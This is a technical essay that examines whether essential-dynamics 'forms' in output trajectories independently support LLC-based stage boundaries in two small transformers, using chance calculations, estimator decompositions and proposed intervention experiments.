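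Simplified models of in-context regression suggest that networks don't always pass through ridge regression during training. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100. Neither run shows the fall and later rise that Carroll and colleagues saw, though a run with an intermediate number of tasks might. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a network with linear attention that learns the components its tasks share before the individual ones, so general structure can come first there too. Stages can also arise without competition between predictors. Mainali and Teixeira (2025) solved the training dynamics of a linear transformer and found that it learns different input directions at different speeds, in stages set by the covariance of the inputs. This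 should not cause stages in the networks of Carroll and colleagues, because their inputs vary equally in every direction.

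## Whether the agreement is independent evidence

Hoogland and colleagues count forms as support for five of the eight LLC boundaries in their two 2024 models. How much support the forms add depends on how many matches would occur by chance and how likely the two signals are to be wrong together.

Two of the five matches are in the language model, with gaps of 500 and 700 steps. The other three come from one run of the regression transformer.

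| LLC boundary | What the LLC curve does there | Matching form | Gap | Ratio of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | pauses in its rise | 2,500 | 1,500 | 2.50 |
| 40,000 | peaks | 34,500 | 5,500 | 1.16 |
| 126,000 | pauses in its fall | 106,100 | 19,900 | 1.19 |
| 320,000 | reaches a trough | none | | |

The regression transformer also has a fourth form, at step 168,900. The team do not match it to any boundary, but suggest it may mark a further division within LR4.

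### How many matches chance would produce

Hoogland and colleagues do not estimate how many matches would occur by chance, but the training steps they published allow a rough calculation. We can place the same number of forms at random steps and count a match whenever one lands within some tolerance of a boundary. Nobody set a tolerance in advance, so we can use the largest gap among the claimed matches.

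For the language model, the tolerance is 700 steps, so each of the four boundaries has a 1,400-step window around it. Together the windows cover 5,600 of the 50,000 steps, or 11.2%. The chance that two forms placed at random both fall within a window is 0.112², or about 1.3%.

For the regression transformer, the tolerance is 19,900 steps. The windows around the first two boundaries merge into one that runs from step 0 to 59,900, and the other two are each 39,800 steps wide. Together, the windows cover 27.9% of the run. If four forms were placed at random, the chance that at least three would fall in a window is 4 × 0.279³ × 0.721 + 0.279⁴, or about 7%.

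Both figures were calculated as if a form could appear anywhere in the run, but the team did not analyse forms in the last stage of either model. Some of the later windows and the gaps between them should therefore not count. The next table gives the result for shorter ranges and for log steps, where the tolerance is a ratio.

| Model | Range | Share of range near a boundary | Matches | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
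| Language | steps 0–50,000 | 11% | 2 of 2 | 1.3% |
| Language | steps 0–25,000 | 22% | 2 of 2 | 5% |
| Language | log steps, 100–50,000 | 10% | 2 of 2 | 0.9% |
| Regression | steps 0–500,000 | 28% | 3 of 4 | 7% |
| Regression | steps 0–320,000 | 37% | 3 of 4 | 15% |
| Regression | log steps, 100–500,000 | 62% | 4 of 4 | 15% |

The second range ends at step 25,000 because the influence range of the language model's second form ends there. If the search stopped at the form itself, at step 17,700, the figure would rise to 10%.

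The last row uses a tolerance of a factor of 2.5 on the log-step axis, because the form at step 2,500 comes at 2.5 times the step of its boundary. The resulting windows cover most of the axis, and the fourth form falls inside one too. Four forms placed at random would all match about 15% of the time, and at least three, the number of matches the team claims, would match about 51% of the time.

Fisher's method combines the chance figures for the two models by multiplying them to get q and then taking q(1 − ln q). With the shorter ranges, 5% and 15% combine to about 4%. Other pairings of the figures above give results from about 0.5% to about 20%. The matches are probably not all luck, but the evidence for this is modest and comes mostly from the language model.

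### How far the calculation can be trusted

Choosing the tolerance after seeing the gaps does little harm in the language model, because 1.3% is also the chance that the larger of two random gaps would be 700 steps or less, which can be calculated without a tolerance. In the regression transformer, the figure does depend on leaving out the fourth form. If we include it and use the largest of all four gaps, 42,900 steps, the chance over the whole run is again about 7%.

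A smooth trajectory can't turn at two neighbouring steps, so real forms are always some distance apart, while randomly placed ones may not be. To keep this spacing, we can shift all the forms along the run by the same amount, wrapping any that pass the end back to the start. About 2% of these shifts give two matches in the language model, and about 5% give at least three in the regression transformer, so accounting for the spacing makes little difference.

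The rule for counting matches matters more. The calculation lets two forms match the same boundary, and if each boundary may count only once, the regression figure for the whole run drops from 7% to about 3%. If the four near-plateaus in the regression transformer also count as boundaries, the figure rises to 23%. A longer list of boundaries makes agreement easier to find, so forms can't give much support to a list lengthened by loosening the tolerance.

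Random placement is also a weak baseline. Networks change faster early in training, so two unrelated detectors could both concentrate their marks there and agree more often than random steps would. Using log steps partly corrects for this. The language result then stays at about 1%, but the regression result weakens. Artificial runs built from random walks would be a better baseline because they would also reproduce the turns that PCA creates by itself.

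### Choices made with the LLC boundaries in view

The calculation treats the forms as given, but people found them by looking at plots when they already had the LLC boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues don't mention hiding the boundaries from whoever marked the forms.

The boundaries also affected the search in at least two ways. The team left out LM5 and LR5, two stages defined by the LLC, and it describes the smoothing of the regression transformer's output trajectory in terms of LLC stages. Adapting the smoothing to the speed of training is reasonable, but smoothing helps determine where vertices appear, so a schedule based on the LLC stages could unintentionally bring the forms closer to the boundaries.

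The standard for a match also varies. In the main text, a form supports a boundary if its vertex is near the end of a stage. In an appendix, the team use the same forms to support substages, and a form counts because its influence range lies inside the substage. The form at step 2,500 supports the boundary at step 1,000 under the first standard and LR2a, a proposed substage from step 1,000 to step 7,500, under the second.

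The influence ranges add more ways to find a match. In the language model, the two ranges start at or just after a boundary, at steps 6,500 and 17,500. In the regression transformer, two of the four ranges instead end at or just before one, at steps 40,000 and 125,000. A form could therefore match a boundary at its vertex or at either end of its range. If any of these three steps could count, the language model's 1.3% could rise to as much as 11%.

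None of this suggests that the team adjusted anything to improve the agreement. They report the boundaries that have no form, and they publish the form at step 168,900 even though it matches none of their main boundaries. The work on the two models also had different leads, Wang for language and Hoogland for regression, according to Hoogland and colleagues. But for each model, the same team produced both signals, and they produced the forms second.

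### Why beating chance is not enough

Even if we could rule out chance, the matches could still be weak evidence that the boundaries are real, because false matches can have other causes.

Some made-up rates show the difference. If forms appear near 60% of real boundaries and near 11% of other steps, finding a form near an LLC boundary multiplies the odds that the boundary is real by 0.6/0.11, or about 5.5. But if whatever produces a false LLC boundary also produces a form nearby 40% of the time, the same finding multiplies the odds by only 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Forms and LLC boundaries would match more often in the second case, and a comparison with random placement would look better, although each match would be much weaker evidence that the boundary is real.

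The two signals provide independent evidence if their errors are unrelated. The signals themselves can be related, and they should agree if both respond to real changes in the network.

Both signals come from the same training run, so an accident of that run could affect both. For example, a batch of unusual data might disturb the weights enough to bend the output trajectory and shift the LLC. But a brief disturbance probably doesn't explain these matches, because both curves are smooth over hundreds or thousands of steps. The learning rate is another possible common cause, but it was constant in the language model. In the regression transformer, the learning rate schedule's only corner is at step 250,000, which is 70,000 steps from the nearest boundary and 81,100 from the nearest form.

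### The loss as a distance between outputs

A more direct connection runs through the loss. Let f(x) be the network's output on input x and f∗(x) the correct output. Treat the outputs on N fixed inputs as a point in a space with N dimensions. The squared distance from this point to the correct outputs is

D = (f(x₁) − f∗(x₁))² + … + (f(x_N) − f∗(x_N))²

which is N times the mean squared error. If the labels contain noise, the expected loss is D/N plus the noise variance, 0.125 in the regression task. The loss therefore measures how far the output trajectory still is from one particular point.

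Hoogland and colleagues use this identity to connect the geometry of weights with the geometry of outputs. If the trajectory keeps a nearly constant distance from f∗ for a while, the weights stay at a nearly constant loss, and vice versa. Forms also involve distance, so one might expect the loss, and with it the LLC, to level off where the forms are.

But a form's centre is not f∗, and distance from f∗ does not measure direction. Suppose a network has two outputs that both start at 1 and should both be 0. If it corrects the first and then the second, the path of its outputs makes a right-angled turn, yet the loss can fall at a steady rate. If the outputs instead move straight towards the target, stop halfway and then continue, the loss has a plateau but the path has no turn.

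The LLC is even further removed from the path, because it depends on the loss at weights that training never reaches. For example, a network whose output is w and one whose output is u³ can produce exactly the same sequence of outputs as they approach the correct output of 0, so no analysis of the outputs could tell them apart. But at the end, the first has the loss w² and an LLC of 1/2, while the second has the loss u⁶ and an LLC of 1/6.

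The identity also applies only loosely to the trajectories the team measured. The language model's loss is cross-entropy, not squared error. The regression outputs include 72 numbers per sequence that do not affect the loss, and in both models the forms use only three principal components.

### How much of the LLC estimate is just the loss

The estimated LLC is more closely connected to the outputs than the true LLC is. The estimate is nβ times the average loss of the sampled weights, minus nβ times the loss of the checkpoint. The second term needs no sampling and is the loss curve turned upside down and rescaled.

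Hoogland and colleagues do not separate the two parts, but we can separate them using their tables. For the language model, nβ is about 21.7. In LM4, for example, the loss fell by 0.40, which by itself raises the estimate by 0.40 × 21.7, or 8.7. For the regression transformer, the step size of 0.0003 and the scaled inverse temperature of 0.01 give an nβ of 2 × 0.01/0.0003, or about 66.7.

| Stage | Change in estimated LLC | Part from the checkpoint's own loss | Part from the sampled weights |
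|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | +26.4 | +50.6 | −24.2 |
| LM2 | +22.5 | +26.5 | −4.0 |
| LM3 | −1.57 | +3.9 | −5.5 |
| LM4 | +8.62 | +8.7 | −0.1 |
| LM5 | +1.77 | +7.4 | −5.6 |
| LR1 | +21.4 | +21.3 | +0.1 |
| LR2 | +149 | +147 | +2 |
| LR3 | −12.3 | +4.7 | −17.0 |
| LR4 | −44.1 | +3.3 | −47.4 |
| LR5 | +3.56 | +1.9 | +1.6 |

In LR1, LR2 and LM4, the fall in the checkpoint's loss accounts for almost the entire rise in the estimate, because the average loss of the sampled weights hardly changed between the start and end of these stages. The rise could still be genuine. The network's new abilities may have been fragile, so that the sampler's noise destroyed whatever training had gained, which is roughly what a rise in complexity should look like. But over these stages the estimate rose by almost exactly as much as a rescaled loss curve would have.

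The five matches therefore differ in how much the LLC adds beyond the loss. It adds least at the step 1,000 boundary in the regression transformer, because the estimate mirrors the loss in the stages on either side. Hoogland and colleagues note that this boundary and the one at step 40,000 are visible in the loss. At step 40,000, however, the estimate stops rising and starts to fall because the sampled weights begin to improve, and the loss curve does not show that improvement.

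The language model's boundary at step 6,500 is a better case for independent evidence. The checkpoint's loss adds about 9 to the LLC estimate per doubling of training steps in LM2 and about 10 in LM3, so its contribution grows at nearly the same rate on both sides of the boundary. The contribution from the sampled weights changes by about −1.4 per doubling in LM2 and about −14 in LM3. The LLC peak there therefore comes almost entirely from the weights around the checkpoint, which the output trajectory doesn't use. The boundary at step 126,000 in the regression transformer is similar, since the sampled weights account for most of the change on both sides of it. At step 17,000 in the language model, both contributions change.

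### A shared cause that leaves degeneracy alone

Learning at two speeds could produce both signals even if the degeneracy of the loss never changed. For example, a network might have two outputs that should both be zero, which training shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t) and e^(−0.02t). Gradient descent with very small steps does this when the outputs are w₁ and 0.1w₂ and the loss is w₁² + 0.01w₂². This loss is quadratic everywhere and has an LLC of 1.

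The outputs move first along one axis and then along the other, and their path has a vertex at about t = 2.5. If localisation is so weak that the sampler always reaches the minimum, the estimated LLC is 1 − nβL, where L is the checkpoint's loss. Plotted against log t, this estimate rises, slows at about t = 1.6 and then rises faster again. With a loose enough tolerance, the slowdown would be marked as a boundary, not far from the vertex on the log scale.

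The agreement in this example would be half right. A stage boundary there is reasonable because the network finishes learning one thing and goes on to another, but the landscape does not become more or less degenerate. Localisation this weak would normally produce negative estimates, which Hoogland and colleagues list among the failures to watch for. A milder error of the same kind would be harder to notice.

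So a match between the two signals is stronger evidence that something changed in training than it is that degeneracy changed. Showing that degeneracy changed requires evidence from the sampled weights, which a turn in the outputs doesn't provide.

### Do forms support the least certain boundaries?

Outside support is most valuable for the four boundaries where the LLC curve only pauses, because a different tolerance could remove them. Three of these have a form, at steps 17,000, 1,000 and 126,000. Of the four boundaries where the curve changes direction, two have a form, at steps 6,500 and 40,000. (One table in the February version lists the boundary at step 320,000 as a near-plateau, although the LLC changes direction there.)

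With only four boundaries of each kind, three against two is no real difference. If the forms simply followed the strongest features of the LLC curve, they should favour its peaks and troughs, and there is no sign that they do. However, the February version does not give the value of the tolerance, so the list of pauses was somewhat adjustable.

### The case for treating the signals as independent

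The two signals are calculated in different ways from different data. To estimate the language model's LLC, the team drew batches from a separate set of a million lines of text, while the forms come from 10,000 individual logits. For the regression transformer, they used about a million generated sequences for the LLC, 1,024 for the outputs, and a different set of checkpoints for each. An unrepresentative text sample or checkpoint would therefore affect only one signal. The same is true of noise from the LLC sampler and of PCA's tendency to bend random walks.

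Measurements that use neither signal, such as the bigram score and attention scores in the language model, also support many of the boundaries. In the regression transformer, the average squared prediction falls to about 0.1 shortly after step 1,000, which shows that the network has learned to predict values close to zero before it can use the context.

A test on inputs drawn with a larger variance than in training supports later boundaries in that network. Between about steps 75,000 and 130,000, the network's predictions got worse for inputs with more than about three times the training variance, while it kept improving on typical ones. This period ends close to the boundary at step 126,000. From about step 320,000, its performance on the high-variance inputs stayed roughly constant. The collapse of its layer-norm weights, which rescale its internal vectors, finished around the same time.

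These measurements support LLC boundaries both with and without a form nearby. Behaviour or structure changes near steps 900 and 8,500 in the language model and near step 320,000 in the regression transformer, although there is no form near any of these boundaries. For the LLC boundaries as a whole, these measurements are much stronger evidence than the forms.

They are not fully independent either. The team first found the stages and then looked for changes that matched them, and a network has so many measurable properties that a determined search could find some change in almost any period. This is less of a worry because Olsson and colleagues had already defined the main induction measures for other models, and because the search did not always succeed. The team found no significant changes in LM5.

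### What happened to the comparison in later versions

The first version of the paper, from 4 February 2024, presented the LLC and essential dynamics as methods of equal standing. The team's post about it, *stagewise development in neural networks*, also introduced them together, as geometric probes for discovering stages automatically, a description that fits the LLC better than the forms.

Later versions of the argument left out the forms. *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, a 2024 workshop abstract by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, used the LLC alone to divide the language model's training into stages. The February and August 2025 revisions of the full paper did the same for both models. Hoogland and colleagues published the full paper that year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

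According to a comment on the August revision, the authors removed the material on essential dynamics and developed it in another paper. That paper is the study of task diversity by Carroll and colleagues. The comment mentions no fault in the forms, and moving a method to its own paper is a normal way to shorten a long manuscript, so the change should not be read as a retraction. However, Carroll and colleagues did not continue the comparison, because they looked for neither forms nor LLC boundaries.

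Hoogland and colleagues dropped the forms but still end every stage at the same step as before in both models. They now validate these boundaries only through changes in behaviour and internal structure. They also state their conclusion more cautiously, calling the results "suggestive evidence" of a link between degeneracy and development.

### What a stronger test would involve

The simplest improvement would be to set the rules before making the comparison. They would need to include a numerical limit on how much the distance to a form may vary and a window for counting a match. A program could then search the whole run, including the last stage, without any information about the LLC. This would remove most of the discretion in the present comparison and add little work, because the outputs take little compute.

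Comparing repeated runs would be a more informative test. In the first version, the team had LLC curves for five runs of the regression transformer and reported that the boundaries came at slightly different steps in each, but they located forms in only one run. If both signals respond to the same events, a run with a late LLC boundary should also have a late form. If the forms match the boundaries of other runs just as well as those of their own run, the agreement may reflect only the usual pace of training. This test would work only if the boundaries vary between runs by more than the error in locating them, which may not be true of the later ones.

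Another test would change the weights without changing the outputs. For example, halving the weights and biases of a layer norm and doubling the weights applied to its output changes neither the predictions nor the true LLC. It can change the estimated LLC, though, because the sampler adds the same amount of noise to every weight. If a boundary moved or vanished after this rescaling, it would be an artifact of the sampler, and a form near it would be a coincidence or have some other cause.

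The most direct test would delay one event without moving the others. Freezing the first layer's attention weights until step 20,000 should postpone the language model's induction circuit without much effect on bigram learning. If the second form and the boundary at step 17,000 both mark the end of that circuit's formation, both should come later, while the boundary at step 900 should stay roughly where it was. Random placement or the analysts' choices would be hard-pressed to explain a shift in both signals. The accompanying change in the loss could still explain it, so the test would also need to check whether the part of the LLC estimate that comes from the sampled weights had shifted too.

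## What a disagreement would mean

The LLC and the output trajectory reflect different properties of a network, so they can disagree even when both are measured perfectly. An LLC boundary without a matching form may result from an error in one of the methods, but it may also help identify what kind of change took place.

### Two cases where both signals are right

Suppose a network computes f(x) = w₁·w₂²·x and the correct output is always zero. If the inputs have mean zero and variance 1, the expected squared error is w₁²w₂⁴. Near (w₁, w₂) = (0, 1), w₂⁴ stays close to 1, so the loss behaves like w₁² and the LLC is 1/2. The loss landscape is more degenerate at (0, 0), where the LLC is 1/4. A network that moves from (0, 1) to (0, 0) along the line w₁ = 0 outputs zero for every input throughout, so its output trajectory is a single point even though the LLC changes.

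The true LLC stays at 1/2 until the network reaches (0, 0). The estimated LLC would fall gradually, because the localisation penalty shrinks the contribution of flat directions. With the language model's settings and γ at 100, the estimate would be about 0.15 at (0, 1) and almost zero at (0, 0). Both estimates are wrong, but the true LLC is also lower at (0, 0) than at (0, 1).

Gradient descent alone would never make this move, since the gradient is zero everywhere on the line, but weight decay could. At the language model's settings, decay shrinks a weight with no gradient to about 90% of its size over the 2,000 steps of LM3, and to about 8% over the whole run. The regression transformer had no weight decay, but many of its layer-norm weights still fell to zero. When such a weight is exactly zero, the weights that multiply the same coordinate in the next layer no longer affect the output,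 which should lower the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues suggest this may be why the LLC falls in LR3 and LR4, but they did not establish the link.

In the opposite case, the outputs change while the LLC does not. Suppose a network's two weights, u and v, are also its two outputs, and the loss is (u² + v² − 1)². Every point on the circle of radius 1 is a minimum, and the LLC is 1/2 at each of them because only the distance from the circle affects the loss. If training drifts around the circle, the LLC stays at 1/2 while the outputs move around the centre at a constant distance, as a trajectory should near a form.

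Squared error and cross-entropy have a single best prediction for each input, so they would not produce this exact circle. But in the regression transformer, essential dynamics also tracks 72 numbers per sequence that are not used in the loss. If we leave layer norm aside, training could rotate the network's internal vectors and adjust the trained weights to match. This would change most of those 72 numbers but leave every prediction and the LLC the same.

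A network could also move between two solutions with equal LLCs through a region where the estimated LLC is higher. If the resulting bump in the LLC curve remained after smoothing, the rule would mark boundaries there, even though the LLC was the same before and after.

### An LLC boundary without a form

Several explanations are possible when the LLC curve has a boundary and the output trajectory has no form nearby.

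| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The network reorganised internally and its outputs barely changed | The full output vector keeps changing in the same direction, while the LLCs of particular heads start to rise or fall |
| The outputs turned outside the top three components | A turn appears with more components, or with PCA on nearby checkpoints only |
| Smoothing merged the turn with another one | Two turns appear with a narrower kernel |
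| The tolerance was too loose | The boundary disappears at a slightly stricter tolerance, and no other measurement changes there |
| The LLC estimate was wrong | The boundary disappears with another sampler or other settings |

The language model's boundary at step 8,500 is a good test case. The tolerance cannot be responsible, because the LLC curve changes direction there.

Estimation error is a more serious possibility. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and three co-authors re-estimated the LLC for the same training run. With nβ raised to 30 and other changes to the settings, LM3 ran from step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500. On children's stories, several human languages and code, the LLC's fall during LM3 flattened out. On scientific abstracts, the fall was larger and continued into LM4. Some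 of the team's additional training runs had no LM3, whereas the latest version of the main paper reports LM3 in all five of its runs. The boundary's position, and perhaps its existence, therefore depends on the settings, the data and the run.

However, Wang's team also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which measures curvature using second derivatives at the checkpoint itself. LLC estimation uses gradients at many nearby points, so the two are unlikely to share the same error. The Hessian trace showed changes at the ends of LM1 and LM3, the two boundaries that have no form, but did not separate LM2 from LM3. The boundary at step 8,500 is therefore probably not just a sampling error, though its exact position is uncertain.

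### LLCs for single heads and kinds of text

An LLC for the whole network cannot show which part changed. Wang's team therefore introduced two refined versions:

- The weight-refined LLC covers one component, such as an attention head. The sampler moves only that head's weights and keeps all the others fixed.
- The data-refined LLC covers the whole network but uses the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code.

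Using both refinements together gives, for example, a measure of how much one head's weights matter for predicting code.

The team applied these measures to the 16 heads of the two-layer language model. The heads' LLC curves were similar at first and then separated. A clustering algorithm sorted the curves into groups that matched the heads' functions, which the team had identified by other means. The heads were the two previous-token heads, the two induction heads, one head that attends mainly to the current token, and 11 multigram heads, which help predict common combinations of tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "neither … nor". In the second layer, multigram heads that had memorised more combinations tended to have higher LLCs at the end of training.

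Several results suggest an internal reorganisation around step 8,500. The team measured how much each head mattered for imitating a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. During LM3, this measure began to fall for the first layer's multigram heads and to rise for heads in the second layer.

Ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average, showed that some heads changed function during training. At step 8,500, head 8 of the first layer helped complete words such as "transient" and "Fitzgerald". By the end of training, it mainly helped match brackets. Head 1 of the first layer helped predict "ago" in phrases like "one year ago" at step 8,500, but by step 50,000 head 1 of the second layer did this instead. Predictions can stay almost the same when a function moves from one head to another, so an LLC boundary could plausibly occur without a form.

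This is only a partial explanation. The ablations compare step 8,500 with step 50,000, so they do not show when the jobs moved. The outputs also changed in LM4, when in-context learning improved, so we would expect some turn in the output trajectory as LM4 began.

Smoothing may have merged two turns in the outputs into one. If the kernel's width is measured in checkpoints, its standard deviation at step 8,500 is about 810 steps. Two equal, gentle turns merge when they are less than two standard deviations apart, or about 1,600 steps here, and unequal turns can merge at greater distances. The ends of LM3 are only 2,000 steps apart, so the outputs could have turned at both ends and still shown a single vertex at step 7,000. That would also explain why the first form's influence range extends past step 8,500.

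We could easily check this without PCA. For each checkpoint, we would measure the angle between the change in all 10,000 logits over the previous 1,000 steps and the change over the next 1,000. An unusually large angle at step 8,500 would mean that the outputs turned there and the search for forms missed it. We would need to compare that angle with angles elsewhere in the run, because random changes in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway.

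### A form without an LLC boundary

Here too, the mismatch could be real or could come from the methods.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The network moved between solutions with similar LLCs | The form recurs in other runs, and its content matches a change in the predictions |
| Only outputs that the loss ignores turned | The form disappears when PCA uses the trained predictions alone |
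| PCA or smoothing created the turn | Artificial runs without stages produce similar forms at similar times |
| The LLC curve paused too briefly to detect | A pause appears with more checkpoints and longer chains |

The actual disagreement is over the regression transformer's form at step 168,900, in the middle of LR4. Loosening the LLC tolerance does little to resolve it, because the next near-plateau is at step 220,000, 30,000 steps after the form's influence range ends.

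LLC estimation could easily have missed a brief pause. The estimate fell by 44.1 over the 194,000 steps of LR4. A pause of 20,000 steps would leave the curve only about 4.5 higher than without the pause, which is close to the standard deviation of repeated estimates (4.2).

The form's timing is also a little suspicious. It falls between two vertices in the plots of an ideal random walk of 500,000 steps, one at about step 160,000 in the PC1–PC3 plot and the other at about step 184,000 in the PC2–PC3 plot. Such a walk has no vertex around that time in its PC1–PC2 plot, so that plot is the most important one to check. The regression transformer does not otherwise look much like a random walk, and the timing may be a coincidence.

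The easiest explanation to test is that only the untrained outputs changed direction. In the first part of LR4, the collapse of layer-norm weights spread from the final layer norm to earlier ones. This could change the network's internal vectors, and most of the tracked outputs are untrained readouts of those vectors. Repeating the PCA with only the eight trained predictions per sequence would show whether the form depends on the untrained outputs. Hoogland and colleagues did not interpret the content of any regression form, so it cannot settle the question yet. If the form still appeared in the repeated PCA and also appeared in other runs, the best explanation would be a real change in the predictions that did not alter the trend in the LLC.

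### A gap in time

A gap between the two markers may come from errors in placing them, or the markers may belong to different events or to different moments of the same event. In the regression transformer, the form at step 106,100 and the LLC boundary at step 126,000 are far enough apart to distinguish some of these explanations.

The choice of axis cannot explain this gap. The boundary is a pause in the LLC's fall, and using log steps moves a pause earlier. On a linear axis, the boundary would come after step 126,000 and the gap would be wider. Placement errors also seem too small to explain the gap. LLC checkpoints are at most about 5,000 steps apart at this point, and the smoothing kernel for the outputs has a standard deviation of about 6,000 steps if its width is in checkpoints. The gap is more than three times either figure.

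The evidence fits better with a single event that the two methods mark at different points. The final layer norm and the weights that read from it stayed close to their initial values until about step 80,000, and most of them then fell to zero by the end of LR3, at step 126,000. The midpoint of this period is step 103,000, close to the form. A turn in principal components often marks the middle of a change, as with the S-shaped learning curve, while the LLC boundary would mark its end. The curvature of the loss also switched from falling to rising at around step 120,000, much closer to the LLC boundary than to the form.

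If this is right, the form should stay near the middle of the collapse in other runs, and the boundary should stay near the end. The form should also weaken or move when PCA uses only the trained predictions. If the gap between the form and the boundary instead varies widely from run to run, the two probably mark different events.

In the language model, the estimator's settings can considerably change the gap between a form and a boundary. The form at step 7,000 is 500 steps from the boundary in the original analysis but 1,500 steps from it with the settings Wang's team used. If the boundary at step 17,000 stayed where it was, the larger gap would raise the probability of two chance matches over the whole run from 1.3% to about 5%.

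The form at step 17,700 has a different problem, because induction learning does not end at a single moment. On code, the LLC of one induction head peaked several thousand steps after that of the other. Wang's team confirmed the order by ablating each head and measuring in-context learning with the other. When they sampled both heads' weights together, the LLC on code peaked where the in-context learning score stopped improving. A gap of 700 steps is small compared with the delay between the heads, so it is weak evidence of which head the form follows. Two of the four runs the team examined had only one induction head. These would be the best runs for measuring the gap, because induction learning ends only once in each.

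### Changes that both signals miss

Both methods combine many predictions, the LLC through an average loss and PCA through weighted sums of outputs. Both could therefore miss a change that affects only a few kinds of token, so finding no change with either method is weak evidence that none occurred.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for such changes with a method called POLCA. It separates the loss by training example and by direction in weight space:

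1. At each checkpoint, find the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, leaving out those already found. At the end, discard directions along which the loss did not fall overall.
2. For each example and direction, estimate how much the network's movement in that direction changed the example's loss. To a first approximation, this is the gradient along the direction times the distance moved. A second term corrects for curvature.
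3. Add up the changes over training, which gives a curve for each example and direction, and group examples whose curves have similar shapes.

One test of POLCA used a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated them by the position of the digit being predicted. Grouping them by their POLCA curves also revealed the skill of carrying, which the ordinary curves did not.

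For the boundary at step 8,500, the same method could show whether some group of tokens suddenly improved there. The dates would need care. Kangaslahti and colleagues date the start of a breakthrough in a curve f by the step t with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed interval. For a falling loss, this formula picks the point where the drop levels off, not where it begins. That happens to suit a comparison with stage boundaries, which should mark the ends of changes.

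POLCA cannot replace the LLC, though, because it uses the directions of highest curvature, and degeneracy depends on the flat ones. In the example with f(x) = w₁·w₂²·x, the loss never changes along the path, so POLCA would find nothing.

### A decisive test

Fixing the rules in advance and marking the forms blind would remove the analysts' discretion, but some forms could still fall near LLC boundaries by chance. To estimate how often this happens, the real trajectories should be mixed with random walks that have the same step sizes before anyone marks the forms. The false-match rate would be the share of random walks with forms near the real LLC boundaries.

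The test also needs changes introduced at known training steps, to measure how often each method misses a real change. For example, researchers could leave all computer code out of the training text until step 20,000 and then add it. If a method often misses changes like this, its failure to detect one elsewhere is only weak evidence that none occurred.

Repeated runs are of limited help. Suppose the true time of an event varies between runs with a standard deviation of 500 steps, and each method dates it with an independent error whose standard deviation is 750 steps. Even if both methods track the same event, their dates will have a correlation of only about 0.31. Detecting this correlation reliably takes about 80 runs. The original language model took about 6 GPU hours to train and 200 more for its LLC curve, so 80 runs would take about 16,500 GPU hours.

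Delaying the induction circuit by thousands of steps would take far fewer runs. Researchers could freeze only heads 2 and 5 in the first layer, the two that would become previous-token heads, rather than all of that layer's attention weights. They could keep these heads frozen until step 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000, using the same initial weights and data in each run. As a control, they could freeze two multigram heads in the same layer for the same number of steps. They would also have to check that no other head took over the previous-token role.

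| What moves when the circuit is delayed | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The form at 17,700 and the LLC boundary at 17,000 | Both depend on the induction circuit |
| Only the form | The LLC boundary has another cause |
| Only the LLC boundary | The form has another cause, and the original match was a coincidence |
| Neither | Both depend on something else, such as the general pace of training |
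| Both, and equally in the control runs | Freezing any heads disturbs training, so the test is uninformative |

An intervention can also split an event instead of moving it. The experiments in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) suppressed a grammatical attention pattern that normally develops in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Ordinary BERT seemed to improve on n-grams of every length at once, while the altered model improved on them one after another, starting with the longest contexts, and its loss fell more gradually. But the ordinary model improved later in training, when checkpoints were further apart, which may be why its improvement looked simultaneous. The delayed and ordinary runs should therefore have equally dense checkpoints around the events being compared, and the matching rules should allow for one boundary becoming several.
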